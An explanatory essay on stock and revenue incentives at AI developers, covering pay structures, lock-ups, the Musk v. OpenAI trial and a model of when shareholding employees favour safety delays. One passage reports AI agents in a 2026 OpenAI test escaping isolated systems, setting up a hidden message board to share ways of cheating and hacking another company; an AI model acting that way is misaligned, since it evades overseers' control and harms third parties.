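# Revenue and stock incentives at AI companies, and their effect on alignment decisions

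## How AI companies pay their staff

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies that build the most advanced AI pay many of their employees partly in equity compensation, meaning shares or rights to shares. This gives employees a financial interest in the company's growth. The employees with this interest include those who train the models, test them for dangerous behaviour, approve their release and describe their faults to the public.

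Stock can create a conflict of interest for staff who make decisions about alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. Their private gain may pull against the judgement their role requires. Having a conflict of interest does not imply misconduct, and a manager who holds shares has one even if they postpone a profitable launch. How often people resist the conflict, and how much is at stake, depends partly on who holds stock, how much they hold, and when they can sell it.

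### The decisions at stake

An alignment-relevant decision is one that affects whether a model behaves as intended, or whether anyone finds and discloses its misbehaviour. Companies assign these decisions differently and publish little about who has final authority over them, so the list below is only a rough guide.

- **Training targets.** Developers choose which behaviour to reward in training, for example how far a model should please its user. Research leads and the teams that refine a model after its initial training usually make this choice, with requests from product teams.
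- **Testing time.** Safety and evaluation teams estimate how long they need. The executives who set the launch date largely determine how long they get.
- **Release.** Senior executives decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what safeguards. Safety staff advise them, and a board may have the power to intervene.
- **Compute for safety work.** Executives and research heads divide a limited supply of computing power among safety research, new models and paying customers.
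- **Disclosure.** Researchers draft the system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and known misbehaviour. Lawyers, communications staff and executives can all influence what goes into it.

Executives take part in all of these decisions, and those who founded the company tend to hold the most stock. Anthropic's seven founders own between 230 and 250 million shares each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. Each stake was worth at least $19 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. On the day of the listing, one of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety. Junior staff make smaller decisions of the same kind, such as whether to spend another week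 on an odd test result.

### Salary, options and stock units

Salary is a fixed sum of cash, so it doesn't change when the share price falls. For technical staff, it may be only about half of total pay. Exame's *De US$ 1 milhão a US$ 23 milhões* (2025) described a senior software engineer who joined Anthropic in mid-2024 on a package of $571,000, of which about $250,000 was stock. For executives, the share can be much smaller. Amodei's pay for 2025 was $17.96 million, of which $654,167 was salary.

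A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an employee with an exercise price of $10 gains $40 a share before tax when the share is worth $50. If the share never rises above $10, the employee gains nothing by exercising the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets stated conditions, usually years of service. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even if the price falls by half. RSU holders therefore have existing value to protect, whereas holders of new options gain only if the share price rises.

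According to NDTV Profit's report on Anthropic's filing, most of the company's restricted stock units require four years of service, and they also required its registration for a stock market listing to take effect. Until November 2026, an employee could therefore complete the required service and still own none of the promised shares.

OpenAI's older form of stock pay was more unusual. Investors funded a for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of its profits, and Sherwood News reported that staff received "profit participation units" (PPUs) instead of ordinary options or RSUs. PPUs were claims on future profits. Holders had nothing to exercise and typically paid capital gains tax when they sold, according to wealth adviser Aspiriant's guide *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026). Newer grants are RSUs, which are generally taxed as ordinary income. In October 2025 OpenAI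 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. All its stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in its value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### One grant from hiring to sale

Outsiders can follow the grant to Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, almost from start to finish because Anthropic had to describe it in its prospectus. A prospectus is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An executive's grant is far larger than an engineer's, but it works in much the same way.

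Rao joined in 2024 and received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The options vested, or became Rao's own, over four years. The schedule had a one-year cliff, so if Rao had left within the first year, none of the options would ordinarily have vested. After twelve months, a quarter of them (3.5 million) vested at once, and about 292,000 more vested each month after that.

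By the end of 2025, Rao had exercised 76,980 options for a gain of $385,285. Another 5.76 million were ready to exercise, and 8.17 million had yet to vest. Anthropic then valued its shares at $17.66, so the unvested options were worth about $134 million above their exercise price. Rao would have forfeited them in an ordinary resignation. At the listing price of $83, the original 14 million options were worth more than $1.1 billion after the cost of exercise. On 27 November 2026, Rao sold 830,000 shares for $75.2 million, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*. MarketBeat does not say which grant those shares came from. If they came from the 2024 options, Rao paid just over $1 million for them.

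Rao's reported pay for 2025 was only $720,250 because the company gave Rao no new award that year. Annual pay figures can leave out nearly all of what a person stands to gain or lose.

Technology companies commonly vest employees' stock over four years with a one-year cliff, but OpenAI has dropped the cliff to compete for recruits, so its new staff begin to earn stock from their first day. The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, gave the old waiting period as six months, while Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, gave it as a year. Employees who leave normally keep their vested stock, although OpenAI previously threatened to take it from departing staff.

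### What the pay figures measure

Most published totals for stock pay are accounting expenses. A company estimates an award's value when granting it, then spreads that expense over the period in which the employee earns the award. The company pays out no cash, and a later rise in the share price does not usually increase the expense.

OpenAI's stock-based compensation for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total, according to financial data it showed investors that summer. The Journal compared this with 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public, and found OpenAI's average about 34 times as high after adjusting for inflation. The gap is narrower as a share of revenue, with stock compensation at 46% for OpenAI, 33% for Palantir, 15% for Google and about 6% on average across the 18. The Decoder's *OpenAI's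 stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* notes that the 46% is a projection for 2025, while the other companies' percentages are for completed years.

Anthropic recorded a stock compensation expense of $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes restricted stock units (RSUs), because those awards depended on a stock market listing that the company did not yet consider probable. On 30 June 2026, it had another $26.8 billion to recognise on awards already made: $23.7 billion for RSUs, over an average of about 2.1 years, and $3.1 billion for options and other awards, over about 1.3 years. This sum is a future charge against profit, not a cash debt or the market value of what employees hold.

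At the end of September 2026, options covered 1.77 billion Anthropic shares and RSUs covered another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied the total by the $83 listing price to get $232.5 billion, about 15% of the company's value, and divided that by 5,300 employees to get nearly $44 million each. Subtracting the options' average exercise price of $2.91 would lower that average by about $1 million. A bigger qualification is that around $85 billion of the total depends on people staying, because staff had not yet completed the required service for the RSU shares when the company listed.

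The average also hides a large gap between early and late hires. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff joined after that. Options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million in stock, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and 5,100 hold more than $1 million. If Hill is right, the median employee holds roughly $10 million, far below the $44 million average. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, but it counted only vested stock and assumed a lower valuation. Both firms relied on models because the filing does not list individual holdings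 outside the top ranks.

### When stock becomes cash

Shares in a private company have no public market, so staff usually wait for a tender offer, an organised chance to sell shares for cash. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock at $210 a share. Fortune (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former employees would take part and that only stock granted more than two years earlier qualified. OpenAI staff sold another $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, at a company valuation of $500 billion. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports a third sale of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, in which OpenAI bought the shares with its own money. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but it has remained private, so its management still has great influence over when staff can sell and who qualifies.

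Anthropic ran similar sales before it listed. Its 2025 buyback let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it completed a much larger offer, worth $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later the shares sold for more than three times as much.

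Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 in an $81 billion offering, the largest on record, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the day at about $97. By 1 December they had traded as low as $73.85 and as high as $115.10. The average award of about 528,000 shares was worth almost $22 million more at the high than at the low.

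Companies that go public normally impose a lock-up, a period of typically three to six months in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Staff other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell up to 35% more after the company publishes its results for 2026. Further releases follow through 2027, and Financial Express gives the full timetable. The founders must wait longer. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first, and the rest after the third-quarter results or 365 days. Anthropic also forbids its executives to hedge, which means using other trades to protect themselves against a fall in the share price.

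After the first two selling opportunities, most Anthropic employees must schedule their sales in advance under a 10b5-1 plan. They commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date, and can set up a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results. Mint reports that US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and that Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives. Anthropic uses them more widely to reduce insider trading and let its leaders speak more freely to staff about sensitive business matters.

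The rule limits trading on inside knowledge, but employees still have a financial stake in the share price. An employee who learns of a serious flaw in a model three weeks before a scheduled sale cannot bring the sale forward, and will probably receive more for the shares if the flaw stays private until then.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's staff receive stock in its parent company, Alphabet, and Meta pays its AI researchers in shares of the whole company. Alphabet and Meta have both been public for years. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that employees at public companies can typically sell shares during the trading windows that follow quarterly results. These employees can learn what their stock will sell for without waiting for a tender offer or a listing.

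The companies differ more in what moves their stock price. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from their AI models, so a postponed release or a damaging test result directly affects the value of their stock. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Alphabet also has a large cloud business. A delay to one model should matter less to their shareholders, although investors now judge both companies partly on their progress in AI. Alphabet's accounts report stock expense only for the whole group, so they can't be used to calculate an average for Google DeepMind to compare with OpenAI's $1.5 million.

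A large holding can offset the weaker link. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered some researchers and executives at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. A researcher with $200 million in Meta stock would lose $2 million if its price fell 1%.

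## Why AI developers seek revenue and pay in stock

Four motives help explain why AI developers pursue revenue and grant so much stock. They have to pay for computing power and keep researchers whom rivals also want. Many of their leaders hope to influence how AI develops, and shareholders can become very rich. One decision can serve all four motives, so it is rarely possible to tell from the decision alone which mattered most. Computing costs are the easiest to check because companies report them in their accounts, while the desire for personal wealth is the hardest because few people put it in writing.

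### Paying for computing power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. Its founders expected progress to come mainly from top researchers' ideas and less from large computers. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations and received credits and discounts from cloud computing companies.

OpenAI's founders changed their minds in 2017, while building an AI to play the video game Dota. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work better than people, and OpenAI says they concluded that it would take billions of dollars a year. That July, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder and a major donor, that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially. Sutskever still thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be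 enough. OpenAI published the email during a legal dispute with Musk, so it had a reason to pick messages that made a for-profit company look necessary. But OpenAI later spent far more than Sutskever had estimated.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The company could sell stakes to investors and offer staff "startup-like equity", but each holder's return was capped. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

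TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. An investor below the cap kept the entire return, and so gained from growth just as an ordinary shareholder does.

The 100-fold cap did not cover every investor, though people often describe it that way. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor. Chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that these had fallen to single digits. The post also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

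Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's mission came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. The company planned to concentrate on research and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. That plan lasted about a year, and by 2020 OpenAI needed to show that its technology could bring in revenue sooner. It built its first product to raise more capital. The company's own history is therefore unusually direct evidence that the need for money changed what it made.

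In December 2024 OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity" at the scale of funding it now required. In a letter to staff the following May, Altman added that the profit cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors (OpenAI, 2025). He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

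OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received every dollar above the investors' limits. In effect, it gave up most of that money for a stake that gains from any rise in the company's value, and it will get additional shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presented the Foundation's interest in the share price as an advantage, since the company's success would pay for more charitable work.

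OpenAI now expects to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Mint. That is at least 75 times Sutskever's figure, although his estimate covered only the hardware needed to build AGI, and much of today's computing power serves customers. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Both companies sell computing power or the chips that provide it, so some of OpenAI's suppliers are also its shareholders. OpenAI has also sought more money from users. *OpenAI files for IPO*, by Eadicicco and Duffy, describes an $8 subscription and the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly expects advertising to be its largest source of revenue by 2030.

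Anthropic's accounts allow a closer comparison of revenue and computing costs. The figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Mint, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Almost $4.6 billion | $7.33 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Almost $9 billion |
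| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion |

After falling short of its computing costs in 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered them in 2026, with billions left over for other costs. But the company's commitments to suppliers have also grown. By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. It expected to incur about half of that before December 2030, which is a little over $100 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate.

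Anthropic can pay its bills in the short term. It had approximately $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Later payments depend on growth or new funding. Some commitments are flexible, such as a deal with SpaceX's AI division worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. But Mint reports that Anthropic must pay for most of its agreed computing capacity whether or not it uses it. If the company held back a model for six months, it would lose sales and still have to pay for most of that capacity.

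Revenue also creates a need for more computing. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, so it bought $5 billion of extra capacity on short contracts at high prices. That purchase was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Computing costs explain why any frontier AI company needs a great deal of money, but the size of these contracts also reflects Anthropic's decision to grow as fast as demand allows rather than turn customers away.

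### Keeping scarce researchers

Computing bills also help explain stock pay, since a company that pays its researchers in shares keeps more cash for computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that start-ups generally have little else to offer, because they earn too little to match the wages scarce experts can demand and banks are reluctant to lend to them. This explanation fits OpenAI's early years better than it fits Anthropic now that the company has $132 billion in hand, although replacing stock with cash would still be expensive.

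Meta's enormous offers in 2025 made researchers more expensive. That August, OpenAI gave one-off bonuses to some of its existing research and engineering staff, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some received millions of dollars. OpenAI later dropped its vesting cliff, the minimum time employees had to stay before any of their stock vested. This does more than the bonuses to attract new staff, but it also gives them less reason to stay, because someone who leaves after three months now takes some stock with them.

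Companies usually retain employees better with stock than with the same sum in cash. Suppose a researcher can choose between $4 million in cash on joining and $4 million in stock that vests evenly over four years. If they leave after a year, they would normally keep all of the cash but lose three-quarters of the stock, worth $3 million at the original price.

A company could get the same result by paying the cash in yearly instalments, but stock can also rise in value. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between one employee share sale in 2023 and another in early 2024. If the researcher's shares rose in the same proportion, the unvested $3 million would become about $8.3 million. A rival would have to match the larger figure, though the researcher's employer would have spent no more cash. If the shares instead lost half their value, a rival could replace what the researcher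 was giving up for $1.5 million.

Keeping staff with stock also gives a stake in profit to people who have power over the company, which is the main subject of the Harvard chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to protect their missions from shareholders who cared only about profit, but then gave large profit stakes to employees and suppliers. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", have more leverage than an ordinary investor because the company can't operate without them. The chapter makes a convincing case that they have power and a financial interest, but describes its account of how they have used them as speculative.

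The shortage of researchers may ease as AI does more of the work. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic has kept hiring so far, and its headcount grew by about 170% over the preceding year. Revenue grew much faster and exceeded $6.6 million per employee, which makes very high pay easier to afford.

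### Gaining influence over how AI develops

A company with leading models can shape what customers expect, what governments hear and what rivals copy. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that part of its impact came from influencing others. Control also mattered to its founders. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit structure, but that the talks ended when the others refused to give Musk full control. Musk also wanted most of the shares, which makes it hard to separate the desire for power from the desire for money.

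A developer may also give up money to influence how AI is developed. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety harder to prioritise.

Anthropic has built much of its identity on the idea that commercial success can serve safety. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The case for the company runs as follows:

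1. Research on the safety of advanced AI needs the most capable models.
2. Building those models requires revenue.
3. A careful company at the front improves the conduct of the others.

There is good evidence that some dangers appear only in capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of more than 1,200 AI agents during testing. The agents escaped from systems that were supposed to be isolated, set up a hidden message board to share ways of cheating, and in some cases hacked another company, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Researchers could not have seen this in a model too weak to do it. OpenAI also says that selling its first product taught it how much real-world safety differs from what it had expected in the lab.

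Safety researchers don't have to build or sell a model to study it, though. The nonprofit evaluator METR analysed the transcripts of the July incident without having trained the agents. But METR needed OpenAI's permission, so Anthropic can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a developer can study its own models whenever it likes. That answer would be weaker if outsiders had better access.

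The computing figures support the claim that frontier models need enormous sums, but revenue is only one source of that money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the middle of 2026, several times its total revenue up to then. But investors want signs that they will get their money back, which is why OpenAI built a product in 2020.

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, says its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. It raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Without a product, it has no launch dates to meet and no customers waiting for computing power. But it still has shareholders, so it may have only postponed the pressure to make money. The billions it raised may also be too little to stay at the frontier, given that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure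 in one quarter.

The claim about rivals' conduct is the hardest to test. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI business agreed that development should slow down. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also promised outside evaluators early access to their systems. This is the kind of change Anthropic hoped to bring about, but it came just after a summer of alarming incidents and a public resignation, which may have influenced these leaders more than Anthropic's example did.

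Rivalry has also sped up the companies' work. OpenAI's researchers had their newest model attempt one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Copying a rival doesn't always make a company more cautious. In the letter that announced the end of OpenAI's profit cap, Altman pointed out that Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when explaining why OpenAI would become one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow its releases.

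For most of its history Anthropic counted AI safety researchers among its closest allies, but several prominent ones broke with it in the months before its November 2026 listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over the same danger.

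Adler was describing acquaintances' opinions, and nobody has measured how common that view is. The reasoning behind it is that if the most capable models are the most dangerous, a careful company that takes the lead may be the first to build a dangerous one. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, and said it remains true to that vision. This describes Anthropic's intentions, but leaves open whether its rivals have become more careful, or whether they would have moved more slowly without Anthropic.

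Anthropic's argument also sets no obvious limit on how much revenue a safety-minded company should earn, and it will favour more growth as long as competitors keep growing. Anthropic's founders and staff become richer by following it. The argument could still be right, but their financial interest is a good reason to look for support from people who own none of the stock.

### Personal wealth

Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, produced revealing evidence about founders' financial motives. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business.

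In August 2017, while OpenAI's founders were debating whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his personal journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" In court on 4 May, he explained that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. By then his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, and he had invested no money to get it. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

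OpenAI had published its own account of Brockman's journal in January, with longer extracts from autumn 2017. Musk's lawyers had quoted a line from that November in which Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. OpenAI pointed out that Brockman then listed a well-funded nonprofit as the next choice and quitting to start something new as the last. It said the founders preferred a for-profit because they doubted a nonprofit could raise enough money.

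According to another entry, it would be "a lie" to promise Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit if they created a b-corp three months later. OpenAI reads this as a refusal to deceive Musk, and says that nobody made the promise.

The longer extracts support OpenAI on one point, because they record real worry about raising billions of dollars through a charity. But Brockman also wrote that Musk could "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit. OpenAI also chose which passages to print, and its post includes notes from September and November but omits the August question about $1 billion.

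The journal shows that one founder was thinking about a personal fortune while helping to choose OpenAI's structure. It can't show that this decided the choice, since the cost of computing was already a reason to make it. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, also had money at stake. OpenAI says that in 2017 he demanded majority ownership and spoke of needing $80 billion for a city on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that the huge rewards for building AGI first "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". When asked, Russell agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing AGI.

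On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had done wrong. Musk said the ruling rested on a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal.

Some people with large stakes in AI companies say they would give them up for safety. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate most of their wealth. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at the company, wrote in September 2026 of being ready to "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Thomas seems sincere, but employees rarely face so clear a choice. A safety team is more likely to ask for two more weeks of testing. Nobody can say how much risk that delay would remove, though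 its possible effect on the share price is easy to guess.

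## How holding stock changes the value of a safety decision

Two more weeks of testing may lower a company's share price, but may also prevent a disaster that would make its stock worthless. An employee who owns that stock therefore has one financial reason to oppose the delay and another to support it. Which reason is stronger depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, and on what else the employee stands to lose.

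### The threshold for supporting a delay

Suppose a delay cuts the value of the company's stock by a fraction d and lowers the chance of a disaster by x. An employee holds stock worth S, which the disaster would wipe out. The employee puts a money value of L on everything else they would lose in the disaster, which may include their life.

The delay costs the employee dS. It also removes a chance x of losing S + L, which is worth x(S + L) to them. They come out ahead when

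x > dS / (S + L)

Suppose S is $5 million, L is $10 million and d is 2%. The delay costs the employee $100,000, and a disaster would cost them $15 million. The delay therefore leaves them better off only if it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than about 0.67 percentage points ($100,000 divided by $15 million).

For society as a whole, V, the value of the company, replaces S, and H, the harm to everyone else, replaces L. Let V be $1 trillion, somewhat less than the $1.5 trillion investor valuation of Anthropic reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Let H be $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The delay now costs $20 billion and a disaster costs $101 trillion, so the threshold is about 0.02%.

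A delay that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points falls between the two thresholds. Society gains about $101 billion from the lower risk, and the delay costs it $20 billion. The employee gains $15,000, but the delay costs them $100,000, so they would be $85,000 better off if the company released the model on time.

The gap comes from the share of each party's possible loss that is in stock. The threshold equals d multiplied by that share, which is a third for the employee and about 1% for society. An ordinary saver with the same L and $10,000 of the stock in a pension fund has 0.1% of their possible loss in it, so they would benefit from any delay that cut the risk by more than 0.002 percentage points. Owning a little stock therefore creates very little conflict, but the conflict becomes significant when the holding is large compared with everything else a person values.

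A bigger holding raises the threshold, though never above d. The employee's threshold would be 1.6% with $44 million in stock, the average at Anthropic's listing price. For a founder with $19 billion, it would be almost exactly 2%. Both calculations use an L of $10 million, which is probably too low for a billionaire, since rich people will usually pay more to stay alive. If L were always twice S, the threshold would stay at 0.67% however rich the employee became.

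The formula slightly overstates the thresholds because it counts the fall in the share price even when the disaster happens anyway. If the initial chance of disaster was 10%, the employee's exact threshold would be 0.60%.

### What a delay costs shareholders

The 2% fall is a guess, and it may be too high for a short delay. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $8 billion in six weeks, which is only 0.6% of its market value. For a 2% fall, investors would have to expect lasting damage, such as customers switching permanently to a rival.

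That could happen, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But even if d were 0.5%, the employee's threshold would be 0.17%, and they would still lose money on a delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They would gain from that delay only if d were below 0.3%.

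Anthropic's shares rose the first time investors could respond to a training delay made for safety reasons. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An employee with $5 million in stock that morning would have gained almost $800,000 by the evening.

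This rise cannot all be credited to the delay. The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, as their addition to an important stock index approached (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that Monday's close, and that Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Other AI companies' shares also rose, with Alphabet gaining 7.4% the same day (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등*, 2026). Anthropic's shares were up only about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), so more than half of the rise came later in the day, when index funds were due to buy.

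Still, the episode is a good reason not to assume that every delay lowers the share price. Investors may welcome a delay that makes an expensive accident less likely, and employees who hold stock would then have a financial reason to be cautious.

Investors have much less reason to reward a company for lowering the risk of human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically". An investor can't profit from correctly predicting extinction, so the share price may respond to the risk of a lawsuit but hardly at all to the risk of extinction.

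### Selling early, options and vesting dates

Employees' pay is more complicated than a block of shares they keep forever. The table changes one feature of the example at a time and assumes money from earlier share sales survives the disaster.

| Case | Cost of the delay | Loss in a disaster | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $100,000 | $15 million | 0.67% |
| Employee sells half the stock after the delay, before any disaster | $100,000 | $12.5 million | 0.80% |
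| Employee sells half the stock before the delay | $50,000 | $12.5 million | 0.40% |
| Employee holds recent options with a gain of $5 million | $1.1 million | $15 million | 7.3% |
| All the stock vests in two months and the employee sells it at once | $100,000 | $10 million | 1.0% |

Selling stock has opposite effects on an employee's incentives depending on whether the sale comes before or after the safety decision. An employee who has already sold half their stock has less to lose from a delay. An employee who plans to sell soon bears the full fall in price from a delay, but will have moved some of their money out of the company before any disaster.

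The second effect is stronger when a disaster would ruin the company but leave its staff otherwise unharmed. If L were only $1 million, planning to sell half the stock would raise the threshold from 1.7% to 2.9%, and planning to sell all of it would raise the threshold to 10%. If humanity went extinct, the cash would be as useless as the shares, so selling early would make no difference.

The case of selling half is fairly realistic under Anthropic's staged lock-up, which restricts share sales by the founders for longer than those by other staff. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the listing. That was about 1.4% of each holding, so nearly all of their stock would still be at risk in a disaster. A long lock-up can remove the extra incentive from selling early, but it doesn't bring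 the threshold below the original 0.67%.

Suppose an option lets an employee buy a share for $100, and the share will be worth $110 if the company releases its model on time. A delay that cuts the share price by 2%, to $107.80, would cut the employee's gain by 22%, from $10 to $7.80. An employee with 500,000 of these options would lose $1.1 million, 11 times the $100,000 that someone with $5 million in ordinary shares would lose.

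This leverage is strongest when the exercise price is close to the share price. Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so at the $83 listing price a 2% fall in the shares would reduce the options' gain by about 2.07%. Most of these options therefore give their holders nearly the same incentives as shares. If the share price is already below the exercise price, an option holder loses nothing immediately when the share price falls further, and may prefer a risky launch that could raise it.

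An employee whose stock vests in two months can't sell it yet, so announcing a delay to the model now would reduce what they receive. If any disaster is likely to come after the stock vests, holding it gives them no financial reason to prevent that disaster. Once they have sold the stock, a delay costs them nothing, so even a tiny reduction in risk makes it worthwhile. They could therefore oppose a delay before selling and support one afterward without learning anything new about the model.

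### The cost of speaking up

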